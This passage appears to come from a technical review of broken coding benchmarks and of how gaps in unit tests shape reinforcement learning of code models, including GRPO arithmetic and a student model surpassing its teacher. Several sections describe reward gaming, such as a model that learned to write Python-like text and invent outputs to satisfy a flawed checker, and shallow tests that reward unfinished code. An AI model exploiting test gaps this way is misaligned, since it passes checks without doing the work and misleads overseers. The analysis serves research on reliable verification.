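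OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation five months later. By then the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that an automated filter had flagged 286 tasks, which the company then reviewed in two ways. AI agents investigated each task repeatedly, running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarises the results as about 30%.

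The July audit did include shallow tests, which OpenAI calls low-coverage tests. The engineers judged this to be the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), compared with 4.1% (about 30) in the agent-assisted review, the largest disagreement between the two reviews. The remaining broken tasks mainly have overly strict tests, descriptions that omit what the tests require, or descriptions that point to the wrong behaviour. The first two categories were called narrow and wide tests in February. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of the third from the Open Library project, where the description specified a single space but the hidden test expected two.

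### Outside checks on SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI sells models that compete on these benchmarks, and both audits attribute failures of such models to flaws in the tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggested that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive for its February decision, since a benchmark whose solutions have leaked into training data can inflate rivals' scores. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that OpenAI published its findings but not its label for each task, so outsiders can't check the labels.

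The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* examined all of the same 731 tasks and judged 15% to 24% unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests. A separate repair effort, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, revised 102 tasks, 75 of which had overly narrow tests, according to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026). *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used a language model to score each task's tests from 0 to 100, and only 461 tasks reached the cut-off of 80.

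The most thorough check was *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, by Dan, Da and colleagues (October 2026). They work at Scale AI and Reflection AI, and Da co-wrote the original benchmark, so they had some reason to defend it. They nevertheless repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. When an engineer repaired an instruction in response to an audit, a second engineer wrote a solution from the new text alone, without having seen the original task or the developers' fix. The team kept the repair only if this solution passed the hidden tests.

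The results support OpenAI's claim that many tests reject correct work. Dan and colleagues looked at 18 tasks that every agent setup had failed before the instructions were repaired. All the leading systems now solve 15 of them with the same hidden tests. In one task, the agents had reported an application as "Sample.app" where the test expected "Sample", but the original instruction did not require them to remove the suffix.

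The next table sorts the flaws by direction, with each task under its main flaw. OpenAI's counts follow from its percentages.

| Direction of the flaw | Verified, February (138 tasks) | Pro, July (731 tasks) | Pro V2, October (731 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects correct work | 75 | about 170 (agents), 180 (engineers) | 403 |
| Accepts incomplete work or gives the answer away | no such category | about 30 (agents), 69 (engineers) | 56 |
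| Other | 7 | none listed | 21 |
| Total | 82 | 200 (agents), 249 (engineers) | 480 |

The October total includes every task with an edited file, so it is not a count of broken tasks. For 223 tasks, the only edits were to grading files, such as the scripts that run the tests. Of the 56 tasks, 34 had insufficient tests and 22 had instructions that revealed part of the solution.

All three audits probably undercount shallow tests, because reviewers mostly started from failed attempts or read the tests without trying to write incorrect patches that would pass them. When the SWE-ABS team strengthened the tests for 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on Verified. The team drew the 150 from tasks that at least one agent had passed, which makes a larger fall likely. Dan and colleagues discarded the shallow tasks they found but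 wrote almost no new tests. The best system's score of 99.4% on their revised benchmark therefore shows that the tasks are solvable, but some of the patches that passed may still be incorrect.

### The same flaws in a reward

None of these audits trained a model on the flawed tasks, but the reward formula implies what each flaw would do.

**Overly strict tests** often produce no training signal. If no rollout on the pylint task defines `get_annotation`, all 16 earn zero and the task only wastes computing time. If 12 rollouts fix the issue and one of those uses the right name, GRPO gives that one an advantage of +3.87 and the other 11 correct patches −0.26, the same as the wrong ones. The student then learns to guess names, or to recall them from a project it saw in earlier training. OpenAI found such recall in GPT-5.2, whose written reasoning on a Django task mentioned a parameter that the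 tests required but the description did not mention.

Tests for unrequested behaviour reward patches that do more than the issue asks. This is risky, since faulty additional changes accounted for 8 of the 22 wrong patches that Wang, Pradel and Liu identified. A description that contradicts its tests is worse. On the Open Library task, a student can earn the reward only by ignoring the instruction and writing two spaces.

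**Faulty graders** add noise and sometimes bias. The original SWE-bench Pro grader could not apply its hidden tests if the agent had edited a data file the tests also changed. Correct patches failed for this reason in 44 runs. Used as a reward, this grader would have discouraged the student from updating test data along with the code, a habit of careful developers.

**Shallow tests** are the only flaw in this group that rewards unfinished work. In one task from the Go project flipt, the tests cover only the error cases of a new cache, so a function that never finds anything in the cache and another that never stores anything both pass and get the same reward as a working cache. A trainer can find many overly strict tests by looking for tasks that no rollout solves, but a shallow test produces a high pass rate, which makes the task look like one the student has learned.

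## How gaps in the tests change what the student learns

A test suite with a low false-positive rate can still give most of its rewards to wrong programs. This happens on hard tasks, where the student writes few correct programs. Those are also the tasks where the student could improve most relative to its teacher.

### Rewards are least reliable on hard tasks

Let p be the chance that a rollout on a given task is correct, and f the suite's false-positive rate. If every correct program passes, the earlier formula for the wrong share reduces to

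$$\text{wrong share of accepted programs} = \frac{f(1-p)}{p + f(1-p)}$$

When 5% of incorrect programs pass the tests (f = 5%) and half of the student's programs are correct (p = 50%), about 5% of the programs that pass are wrong. When only 2% of the student's programs are correct, about 71% of those that pass are wrong. This share reaches one half at p = f/(1 + f), which is 4.8% here. On harder tasks, where p is lower, a program is more likely to pass because of a gap in the tests than because it is correct.

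To surpass its teacher, a student has to start solving tasks on which it now nearly always fails, and the rewards are least trustworthy on those tasks.

If the student samples eight independent rollouts on a task with the same p of 2% and f of 5%, there is a 44% chance that at least one passes, in which case the task produces a training signal. In about two thirds of the groups with at least one pass, every program that passed is wrong.

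A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so real rollouts on one task are not independent. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found substantial dependence among the errors that a single verifier (any automatic checker, such as a test suite) made within a group, although it could not separate the verifier's contribution from differences in task difficulty. Dependence makes uniform groups more common. If all eight programs contain the same mistake that the tests miss, they all earn 1, every advantage is zero, and the group does not train the student to avoid the mistake.

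### One false positive in a group of eight

GRPO turns these errors into updates. In a group with two correct programs, one false positive and five programs that fail, the mean reward is 3/8 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each accepted program gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, or about +1.29. If a group has one false positive and seven programs that fail, the mean is 1/8 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the false positive gets an advantage of about +2.65.

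| Group | Program | Advantage with the flawed suite | Advantage with a perfect suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct, one false positive, five failures | Correct | +1.29 | +1.73 |
| | False positive | +1.29 | −0.58 |
| | Failure | −0.77 | −0.58 |
| One false positive, seven failures | False positive | +2.65 | no signal |
| | Failure | −0.38 | no signal |

In the first group, the false positive diverts some reinforcement from the correct programs, but they still receive two thirds of the total. In the second, the flawed suite gives a wrong program twice the advantage that a correct one received in the first group, whereas a perfect suite would have left the student unchanged. The student also becomes less likely to produce the seven failed programs, including any that needed only a small fix.

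### Random errors and systematic errors

The effect of a single bad update depends on whether later updates repeat it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a verifier's errors *random* if their probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, not on the task or what the answer looks like. Otherwise, the errors are *systematic*. A test that sometimes times out because the machine is busy produces nearly random errors. A missing test case produces systematic errors because the same wrong program passes on every attempt.

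An average false-positive rate doesn't show whether the tests' errors are random or come from a gap. Suppose that a student writes 100 kinds of wrong program equally often and that the false-positive rate f is 5%. If the errors are random, every kind passes one time in twenty and receives an average reward of 0.05, against 1 for a correct program. Over many groups, training makes all 100 kinds less likely. If the errors come from a gap, five kinds might pass every time and the other 95 never. The false-positive rate is still 5%, but those five kinds receive the same reward as a correct program.

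### When a student still learns from a noisy reward

Most theory covers random errors. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how GRPO changes the chance p of a correct program when the verifier has false-positive rate f and false-negative rate g. A correct program earns 1 − g on average and a wrong one earns f. The difference between them is Youden's index,

$$J = 1 - f - g$$

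After GRPO divides by the standard deviation σ of the rewards, the average advantage of a correct program exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct program and one kind of wrong program, p then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma} \, \big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive whenever p lies between 0 and 1, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, the student improves. At zero it drifts, and below zero it gets worse. Noise with a positive J slows learning without changing where it ends, hence the title. By the paper's rough rule, halving J doubles the number of steps.

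To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems with eight rollouts each, flipping test results at random. The model started at a pass@1 of 12.8% on validation problems. After 1,410 steps, it had reached the following scores:

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
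| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The change of direction occurs at J = 0, as the theory predicts. But the noisy runs ended before they could catch up with the clean one, so they don't confirm that noise leaves the final score unchanged. The "clean" reward also came from a finite test suite with gaps.

False positives cost more than false negatives at the same J, and the equation suggests why. On a task that the student solves 13% of the time, J/σ is 1.55 with only the false negatives and 0.68 with only the false positives. False positives fill the groups with passes, so a correct program stands out less. (The paper itself links the gap to its convergence rates for late in training, but these favour the run with false positives only.)

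In this theory, the student learns only if J is positive, the tests' errors are random, and the student already writes a correct program now and then, because p stays at zero if it starts there. If training also penalises drift from a reference model, the student settles between that model and full correctness, so more training steps alone may not recover the correctness lost to noise.

In most experiments with random noise, students tolerate a good deal of it. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, flipped rewards while training an 8-billion-parameter model on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. Average validation reward stayed within one percentage point of the clean run at noise rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. They caution that their confidence intervals don't rule out larger losses and that the results don't establish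 a general threshold.

Other results fit the theory less well. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes one in which a Llama model collapsed when researchers flipped the rewards on 30% of questions. J was 0.4, so the theory predicts only slower learning. The survey also describes an experiment that trained a Qwen mathematics model on random rewards, for which J is zero. The model's score on a standard benchmark still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. The gains largely vanished on a newer benchmark and did not carry over to Llama or OLMo models. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one possible explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the older benchmark in earlier training. A rising score is therefore weak evidence that the reward was informative.

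### Correcting for a known error rate

A trainer who knows f and g might try to correct for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat the verifier as a channel that flips the true reward at fixed rates. If f + g is below 1, they can undo the flips on average by replacing the observed reward r with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - f}{1 - f - g}$$

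This shifts and rescales every reward in the same way, so GRPO's own normalisation would cancel it. Cai and colleagues therefore apply the correction after normalisation. When J is small, the denominator is also small and the corrected rewards vary widely, so they also offer a second method that reweights the update using only the false-negative rate.

On math tasks, both corrections worked even when the error rate depended on the answer's format. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 20.3% before training. Its average fell to 17.6% after training with uncorrected noisy rewards, but rose to 31.2% and 31.9% with the two corrections.

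Neither method can repair a gap in a test suite. With f at 5% and g at zero, the formula gives a passing program 1 and a failing one −0.05. A false positive still receives the same reward as a correct program, and no other rule based only on pass or fail can separate them. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove more broadly, in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, that what a trainer can observe during such training is not, in general, enough to detect accepted errors, or to guarantee reducing them without sacrificing correct answers. Doing better requires outside information about correctness, such as an audit of accepted programs.

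### What happens when the student can repeat an error

Rad and colleagues' equations hint at the effect of a systematic gap in the tests. When a task has several correct solutions, GRPO gradually replaces the others with the one the student wrote most often at the start. A test suite with a fixed gap rewards the wrong programs it accepts as if they were correct. The student should therefore likewise converge on whichever accepted program was most common at the start, which on a hard task may be a wrong one.

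Egashira and colleagues tested the effect of systematic errors directly. They used sums of decimal numbers rather than code because a program can check every sum exactly. They trained two models, one with 1.7 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, and built a different flaw into the checker for each run. Random errors only delayed learning. When the checker rejected correct answers in a particular format, learning was also only delayed, as the model first stopped using that format and then learned normally.

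False positives did more damage. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close to the right one, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, so almost every rollout earned the reward, the advantages vanished, and accuracy stalled below the clean run's. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model opened with that word and kept doing mostly sound arithmetic, but its accuracy also stalled. When the trigger was "python", accuracy collapsed to 0.6%, against 85.6% with a correct checker. The model had learned to write Python-like code and invent the output, rather than just insert the word.

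The size of the fall depended on how often the model produced the trigger at the start and how much extra reward the trigger brought, not on the initial error rate, which could be very low even in a run that collapsed. Accepting near misses is probably the flaw most like an incomplete test suite, since both reward answers that get the easy parts right. If so, training is more likely to stall than to collapse.

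Real gaps have so far appeared to do less harm than these artificial ones. In a controlled experiment, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model twice on the same 250 MBPP tasks, for 400 steps and with five random seeds. One version was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing the roughly one hundred extra tests from the EvalPlus project. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. Yet on held-out tasks, evaluated with the extra tests, the model trained on the stronger suite scored only 0.20 points higher, with an upper bound of 0.75.

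The rewarded false positives appeared from the first training steps and did not become more common, even when the researchers doubled the length of training. Samples from the untrained model already contained the same wrong outputs. The student kept being rewarded for mistakes it already made, and the researchers found no sign that it learned to look for new gaps. Sampling 16 programs per task before training was enough to predict fairly well which tasks would reward false positives (a rank correlation of 0.80).

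This is the most direct evidence on ordinary unit tests, but it covers only models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on very short tasks, and a stronger student may find gaps that these models could not. The wider literature is also limited. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks are mathematical. None trains a model on agentic tasks, such as repairing a software project over many steps.

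### Trying again until the tests pass

Researchers had already met the same problem without any training. If a model can check its own work, it can keep writing programs until one passes and return that one. With a perfect verifier, more attempts can only help. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examines what happens when the verifier is a set of unit tests that pass some incorrect programs.

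By the formula above, an accepted program for a single task is wrong with probability f(1 − p)/(p + f(1 − p)), regardless of the number of attempts. With p at 2% and f at 5%, that is 71% of the time. A larger budget of attempts does change which tasks the model completes. The model finishes easy tasks within a few attempts, so the extra attempts mostly add hard tasks, where more of the accepted programs are wrong.

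According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of later theory, the ceiling depends on how many correct answers a verifier still accepts when it is set strictly enough to accept almost no wrong ones. Trials with only a few attempts can't predict the ceiling. A suite that already requires every test to pass has no stricter setting, so only new tests can raise its ceiling.

The false-positive rate also changes with the model. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often, so users should remeasure a verifier's error rates whenever they change the model. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

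A rate measured on the student before reinforcement learning may not describe it afterwards, because the model changes at every step. If training raises p from 2% to 10% and f stays at 5%, the share of accepted programs that are wrong falls from 71% to 31%. If f also rises to 15%, because the remaining mistakes are subtler, the share falls only to 57%. Nobody has yet directly measured this drift in f during training for reference-based verifiers, such as unit tests, and the false positives in the MBPP experiment did not grow.

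### Binary and pass-rate rewards

A binary reward gives no signal when all the programs in a group fail, as they usually do on hard tasks. Rewarding programs for the share of tests they pass might help. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two rewards in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, holding everything else fixed. They trained three models on 3,521 contest-style problems, with 16 rollouts per problem and 768 updates, and tested them on 403 others. They also trained one of the models with RLOO, which compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others but does not divide by the standard deviation.

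| Model and method | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass-rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| The same model, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

The pass-rate reward sped up early training of the distilled model under GRPO, but its lead over the binary reward disappeared. At 16 attempts, it was behind in all four comparisons by about two points, or roughly eight problems. For the distilled model under GRPO, which training problems were solvable was also nearly the same with either reward, matching 97% of the time. Giving harder tests more weight did not help, nor did switching from the pass-rate to the binary reward after a third of the training.

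In groups whose scores varied, 47.2% of the rollouts passed some tests but not all, so a lack of partial scores was not the cause. To see how these scores affected the model, Li and colleagues took 392 tasks on which no rollout in the group had passed every test. For each task, they found a full solution written by DeepSeek-R1, applied one small update from the group's pass-rate rewards, and measured whether the model became more likely to write that solution. On average, the probability barely changed. Updates from single rollouts often raised or lowered it, but these effects largely cancelled out.

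Their example asks for a matrix in which each entry is the product of all the other entries of a given matrix, modulo 12345. One program multiplies all the entries together and divides by each in turn. It passes 84% of the tests before the enormous numbers make it run out of time, and no small fix would make it pass the rest. Another program is closer to a correct solution but has a logical error and passes fewer tests.

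Suppose that the first program, a dead end, scores 0.84, the second, which is nearly correct, scores 0.10, and six others score 0.30 each. GRPO gives the first an advantage of +2.50 and the second −1.22. A binary reward would have given both an advantage of zero.

Li and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to label every failed program as either close to the reference or fundamentally different from it. Both types appeared in 318 of the 392 groups, and in 116 of those 318 (36.5%) a fundamentally different program had the highest pass rate. In 225 of all 392 groups (57.4%), training would have reinforced a fundamentally different program while discouraging a close one.

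The explanation is plausible, but the measurements depend heavily on DeepSeek-R1, which supplied both the labels and the reference solutions. An update towards a different correct solution could be counted as no progress. The main comparison avoids this problem because it only counts programs that pass the benchmark tests, but for the same reason it can't show which reward led to fewer false positives.

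A pass-rate reward does not solve the problem of the lone false positive either, because GRPO's normalisation preserves only relative differences within a group. If one wrong program passes every test and seven others each pass 90%, the wrong program still gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if the others had passed none.

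## Training a student past its teacher on tests

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter student, built at NVIDIA, that outscored its 671-billion-parameter teacher on contest programming problems. The student first imitated the teacher and then went through several rounds of reinforcement learning. It finished one to three points ahead on the main benchmark. Most of its improvement after imitation came from a stage that ran no tests.

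### Why imitation tends to stop at the teacher

The imitation loss has a known minimum. Let q be the teacher's probabilities for the next token and p the student's. Averaged over text that the teacher writes, the loss at one position is

$$-\sum_v q(v)\log p(v) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

H(q) is the teacher's uncertainty, which the student can't change. KL(q‖p) measures how much the teacher's and student's probabilities differ, and it is zero only when they are equal. A student that imitates the teacher perfectly therefore also copies its mistakes. A small student usually falls short of perfect imitation. It also trains only on continuing partial outputs that the teacher wrote, but later it has to continue its own, some of which the teacher would never have produced.

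*Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter, 2026) describes keeping only verified answers as standard practice. This gives the student a better target than the teacher's average attempt. If the teacher solves a task in three attempts out of ten, the student trains only on the successes, and a student that imitated them perfectly would pass every time. The student's ceiling is then roughly what the teacher can solve given many attempts. Filtering would help most on tasks the teacher rarely solves, but most of the programs that pass the filter on those tasks may be wrong.

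A trainer can also use the teacher's failures. Training a teacher with GRPO produces millions of rollouts with rewards, which Tiwari and colleagues reuse in two steps. The student first imitates rollouts from tasks that the teacher always solved. It then trains on tasks with mixed results by direct preference optimisation, which makes a passing rollout more probable relative to a failing one. Across mathematics and Python tasks, this matched the standard procedure on average without new samples from the teacher, though preference training alone collapsed on the weaker students. Because the student also learns to avoid some of the teacher's mistakes, its goal is no longer exactly to copy the teacher, but the tests still determine which rollout is preferred.

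Combining teachers might also get around the limit. If one teacher is good at graph problems and another at text processing, a student of both might beat either on a mixed benchmark. Kim (2026), in *Compete then Collaborate*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on pooled solutions from Claude, Codex and Grok that had passed hidden tests. The student's score on 150 MBPP problems fell from 76.7% to 72.7%, and it solved two of 68 harder contest problems, down from four. Training on a single teacher's solutions also lowered the MBPP score, both for this student and for a 32-billion-parameter one. Kim concludes that imitation passes on style, which a competent coding model already has. That may be right, but the single-teacher runs used only 197 problems, so they are weak evidence about imitation at the scale that large developers use.

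Kim then trained the 7B student by GRPO, with a pass-rate reward and a small bonus for correct formatting. It solved five of the 68 contest problems after 200 steps, up from four. A longer run reached six between steps 250 and 750 and dropped back to five by step 1,000. Kim reports the peak as a 49% relative improvement and calls the direction of the change robust, but the gain is only one or two problems. The 95% Wilson intervals for four and six out of 68 overlap widely, at about 2% to 14% and 4% to 18%. The student also solved a far smaller share of problems than its three teachers, which had solved between 50% and 69% of 150 similar problems.

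### What a test reward changes

In reinforcement learning the student tries to maximise its average reward over programs that it writes itself:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{C \sim \text{student}}\,[R(C, T)]$$

This expression does not include the teacher's probabilities. A program that the teacher would never have written earns full reward if it passes the tests, so in principle the goal does not limit the student to the teacher's level.

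The student has to find a better program before training can reinforce it. With eight rollouts per task, an approach that the student takes 1% of the time appears in about 8% of groups, and one it takes 0.1% of the time appears in fewer than 1%. Imitation can make a useful approach common enough to appear. Since R is also 1 for an incorrect program that passes the tests, the test suite, including its gaps, replaces the teacher as the limit on the student.

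### How NVIDIA trained the 14B student

The student started from Qwen3-14B-Base, which NVIDIA had not previously trained for reasoning. For the imitation stage, the original DeepSeek-R1 wrote 1.42 million code solutions of up to 16,000 tokens, and a newer version, DeepSeek-R1-0528, wrote 1.39 million more of up to 32,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues treat the newer version as the teacher. For the code data, they describe length limits and the removal of text that overlaps with benchmarks, but they don't mention checking that the solutions pass tests.

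Five rounds of reinforcement learning followed, each on one kind of task: human preferences, instruction following, mathematics, contest programming and software repair. Only the contest programming stage used a test reward, which was binary, with eight rollouts per problem. The team chose its problems in three steps:

1. They gathered problems with unit tests from TACO, APPS and other public collections. They removed problems that need a special checking program and those whose tests covered edge cases poorly.
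2. They dropped problems that an older 7-billion-parameter model solved in all eight attempts.
3. They dropped problems that the teacher failed in all eight attempts.

This left 9,800 problems, none of which had appeared in the imitation stage. The team gives no error rate for the remaining test suites. An audit by He and colleagues found that TACO's tests accept many wrong programs on hard problems, so the coverage filter had many weak test suites to remove.

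Dropping problems that the teacher never solves saves computing time and removes many tasks with broken tests. It also limits the student's practice to problems the teacher appears able to solve. The filter is rough, though. If attempts are independent, the teacher has a 43% chance of failing all eight attempts at a problem it solves 10% of the time, and the problem is then dropped. A problem beyond the teacher stays in only if its tests accept a wrong program, which has a 34% chance of happening over eight attempts when the tests accept 5% of wrong programs.

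The test-rewarded stage ran for only 64 steps of 128 problems each, or 8,192 in total, which is less than one pass through the 9,800 problems. Testing adds to the training time, and even after the team sped it up, checking one batch of 1,024 programs took about seven minutes in their example. A student that sees most problems no more than once has little chance to learn the gaps in a particular test suite, although it could still pick up a habit that many suites reward. The result is therefore weak evidence of what much longer training against the same tests would do.

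To discourage the student from switching languages in the middle of its reasoning, the team first gave such rollouts a reward of −1, but coding performance suffered. With this penalty, GRPO can reward failed programs. If all eight programs in a group fail and one also mixes languages, the other seven score above the group's average and receive an advantage of about +0.38. With a reward of 0 for mixed languages, all eight score zero and the group has no effect on training.

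### Where the gain came from

Wang and colleagues tested the student after every stage on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems. Their version 5 set covers problems from August 2024 to February 2025, and version 6 extends to May 2025.

| After this stage | Source of the reward | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | none | 66.1 | 63.1 | 34.5 |
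| Human preferences | a model trained on human choices | 75.2 | 72.3 | 38.8 |
| Instruction following | rules and the same model | 75.3 | 72.7 | 38.4 |
| Mathematics | checked answers | 75.2 | 72.4 | 39.7 |
| Contest programming | unit tests | 78.0 | 74.8 | 39.6 |
| Software repair | similarity to the real fix | 77.5 | 74.6 | 43.1 |
| *Teacher* | | *74.8* | *73.3* | *57.6* |

After imitation, the student was nearly nine points below its teacher on v5. By the time training with a test reward began, it was 0.4 points ahead. The contest programming stage, which used that reward, then added 2.8 points on v5 and 2.4 on v6, where the student went from 0.9 points behind the teacher to 1.5 ahead. Because the stages ran in a fixed order, the 2.8-point gain is the test reward's effect after the earlier stages, and it might have been larger if the test reward had come first.

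The large jump came from the human preferences stage, which added just over nine points on both versions. Its prompts deliberately excluded mathematics and contest programming. A 72-billion-parameter reward model, trained on pairs of answers that people had ranked, scored each response. The student was limited to 12,000 tokens per response, and a response with unfinished reasoning at that limit usually got a low score. The team attributes the gain to less rambling and repetition. In a related 8-billion-parameter model, reasoning became much shorter while accuracy rose on easy, medium and hard problems.

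The student's score after imitation probably understated what it had learned. If it could already solve many of these problems but rambled or ran out of tokens, training it to finish would raise its score without teaching it any programming. Reinforcement learning did take this student past its teacher, but a reader who assumes that "reinforcement learning" means a test reward would draw the wrong conclusion.

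The 8B model gained more from training with the tests, 4.7 points on v5 and 4.1 on v6. Most of the improvement was on medium and hard problems, since it already solved over 99% of the easy ones. It passed the teacher on v5 with a score of 75.3, then fell to 74.3 after the software repair stage. The team attributes changes of this size to ordinary variation between checkpoints and evaluations, and the 14B student's 1.3-point lead on v6 is not much larger.

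### How fair the comparison is

The student and teacher were tested under closely matched conditions on LiveCodeBench. The student could use up to 64,000 tokens at a sampling temperature of 0.6, and its score is the average of eight attempts per problem. The teacher's model card, which NVIDIA also hosts, lists the same token limit and temperature, but 16 attempts per problem. The card also lists the same score of 73.3 for August 2024 to May 2025.

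The two versions of the benchmark share most of their problems, however. All 279 problems in v5 fall within the period covered by v6, which has 454. Subtracting one from the other gives a score on the 175 newest problems: about 70% for the student and 71% for the teacher. The student's lead on v6 thus comes entirely from the older problems. (This is a rough calculation, because the model card gives no v5 score for the teacher and the two figures may come from different evaluations.)

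Results on LiveCodeBench Pro, a harder collection drawn mainly from top contests, favour the student more clearly.

| LiveCodeBench Pro problems | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025, easy | 71.6 | 57.3 |
| First quarter of 2025, medium | 16.3 | 6.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025, easy | 68.9 | 63.9 |
| Second quarter of 2025, medium | 10.5 | 7.0 |

These scores support the claim that the student passes more contest tests than its teacher, but they don't show that its programs are correct more often. Nobody in this comparison read the accepted programs or ran them against stronger test suites, and the student's last programming stage had selected for passing similar tests. On the medium problems from the second quarter, the student had already matched its teacher's score of 7.0 after imitation alone, so imitation tends to leave a student below its teacher but doesn't always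 do so.

### The gap on repository repair

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, the student finished 14.5 points below its teacher. Training on unit tests doesn't appear to have caused this gap. The student was 23.1 points behind right after imitation, and reinforcement learning narrowed the gap. The contest programming stage barely changed the student's score (39.7 to 39.6) and raised the 8B models' scores by about a point.

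In the software repair stage, Wang and colleagues compared each patch with the developers' fix instead of running tests. Running each patch requires its own software environment, which they say had limited earlier projects to around 10,000 training tasks. A patch identical to the developers' fix scored 1, a patch that changed nothing scored 0, and one that could not be parsed scored −1. For all other patches, a 72-billion-parameter model was given both patches and asked whether the student's resolved the issue, and the reward was the probability it assigned to "yes". In a trial on an earlier version of the student, this model-based reward raised the share of resolved issues from 38.8% to 42.3%, while scoring patches by their wording alone raised it to 41.2%.

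A judge of this kind can reject a valid fix that looks unusual, or approve one that looks right but fails when it runs. Neither weakness involves incomplete tests, so the 14.5 points can't measure their effect.

The conditions were also less equal here. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, which gives the teacher's settings, both models used Agentless, a fixed procedure that finds the relevant files and then prompts the model for a patch. But the student used a simplified version with its own method of finding files, and its responses were limited to 32,000 tokens, half the limit in the teacher's model card. When the student generated many patches for each issue and used tests to choose among them, its score rose to 53.8, still below the teacher's 57.6.

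### New ability or better aim

A student can outscore its teacher on single attempts without learning to solve any new tasks. Any model fails some tasks that it could solve on another try, so the student can move ahead just by failing these less often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current reinforcement learning with checkable rewards mostly has this effect.

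Their evidence is pass@k, which for a single task solved with probability p is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a model solves two tasks 10% and 2% of the time before training, and 60% and 0% of the time after. Its average pass@1 rises from 6% to 30%, but with 256 attempts at each task, the untrained model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model can solve only the first. Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, code and visual problems. Trained models did better at small k, but the models they started from overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. In one mathematics run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily.

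The code experiments tested DeepCoder-14B and a 7B model trained for 832 steps on 12,000 contest problems. DeepCoder is closer to the student-teacher case because it started from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Both models showed the same crossing of the curves. The starting models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could solve.

By contrast, a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved more mathematics problems than its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that a teacher can pass on ways of reasoning that a student lacked, whereas reinforcement learning mainly makes the student choose its existing ones more reliably. Rad and colleagues' theory of GRPO gives a reason to expect some narrowing in the student's range of solutions, because in its equations the most common accepted solution gradually displaces the others.

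A weakness of the code results is that Yue and colleagues relied on unit tests alone to judge correctness. They assumed that guesswork would almost never pass every test, and so took pass@k as a reliable sign of ability. For mathematics, they also read samples of the reasoning behind rare correct answers. AlphaCode's hand checks showed that wrong programs can pass a weak test suite when a model makes many attempts. Even if a suite accepts only one wrong program in a thousand, a model that cannot solve the task has a 12% chance of passing at least once in 128 independent attempts. The starting model also tends to write more varied programs, which makes it more likely to produce a wrong one that the tests miss. Some of its apparent advantage at large k may therefore come from false positives. It is unclear whether they could explain the whole crossing, but the similar result in mathematics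 suggests that they don't.

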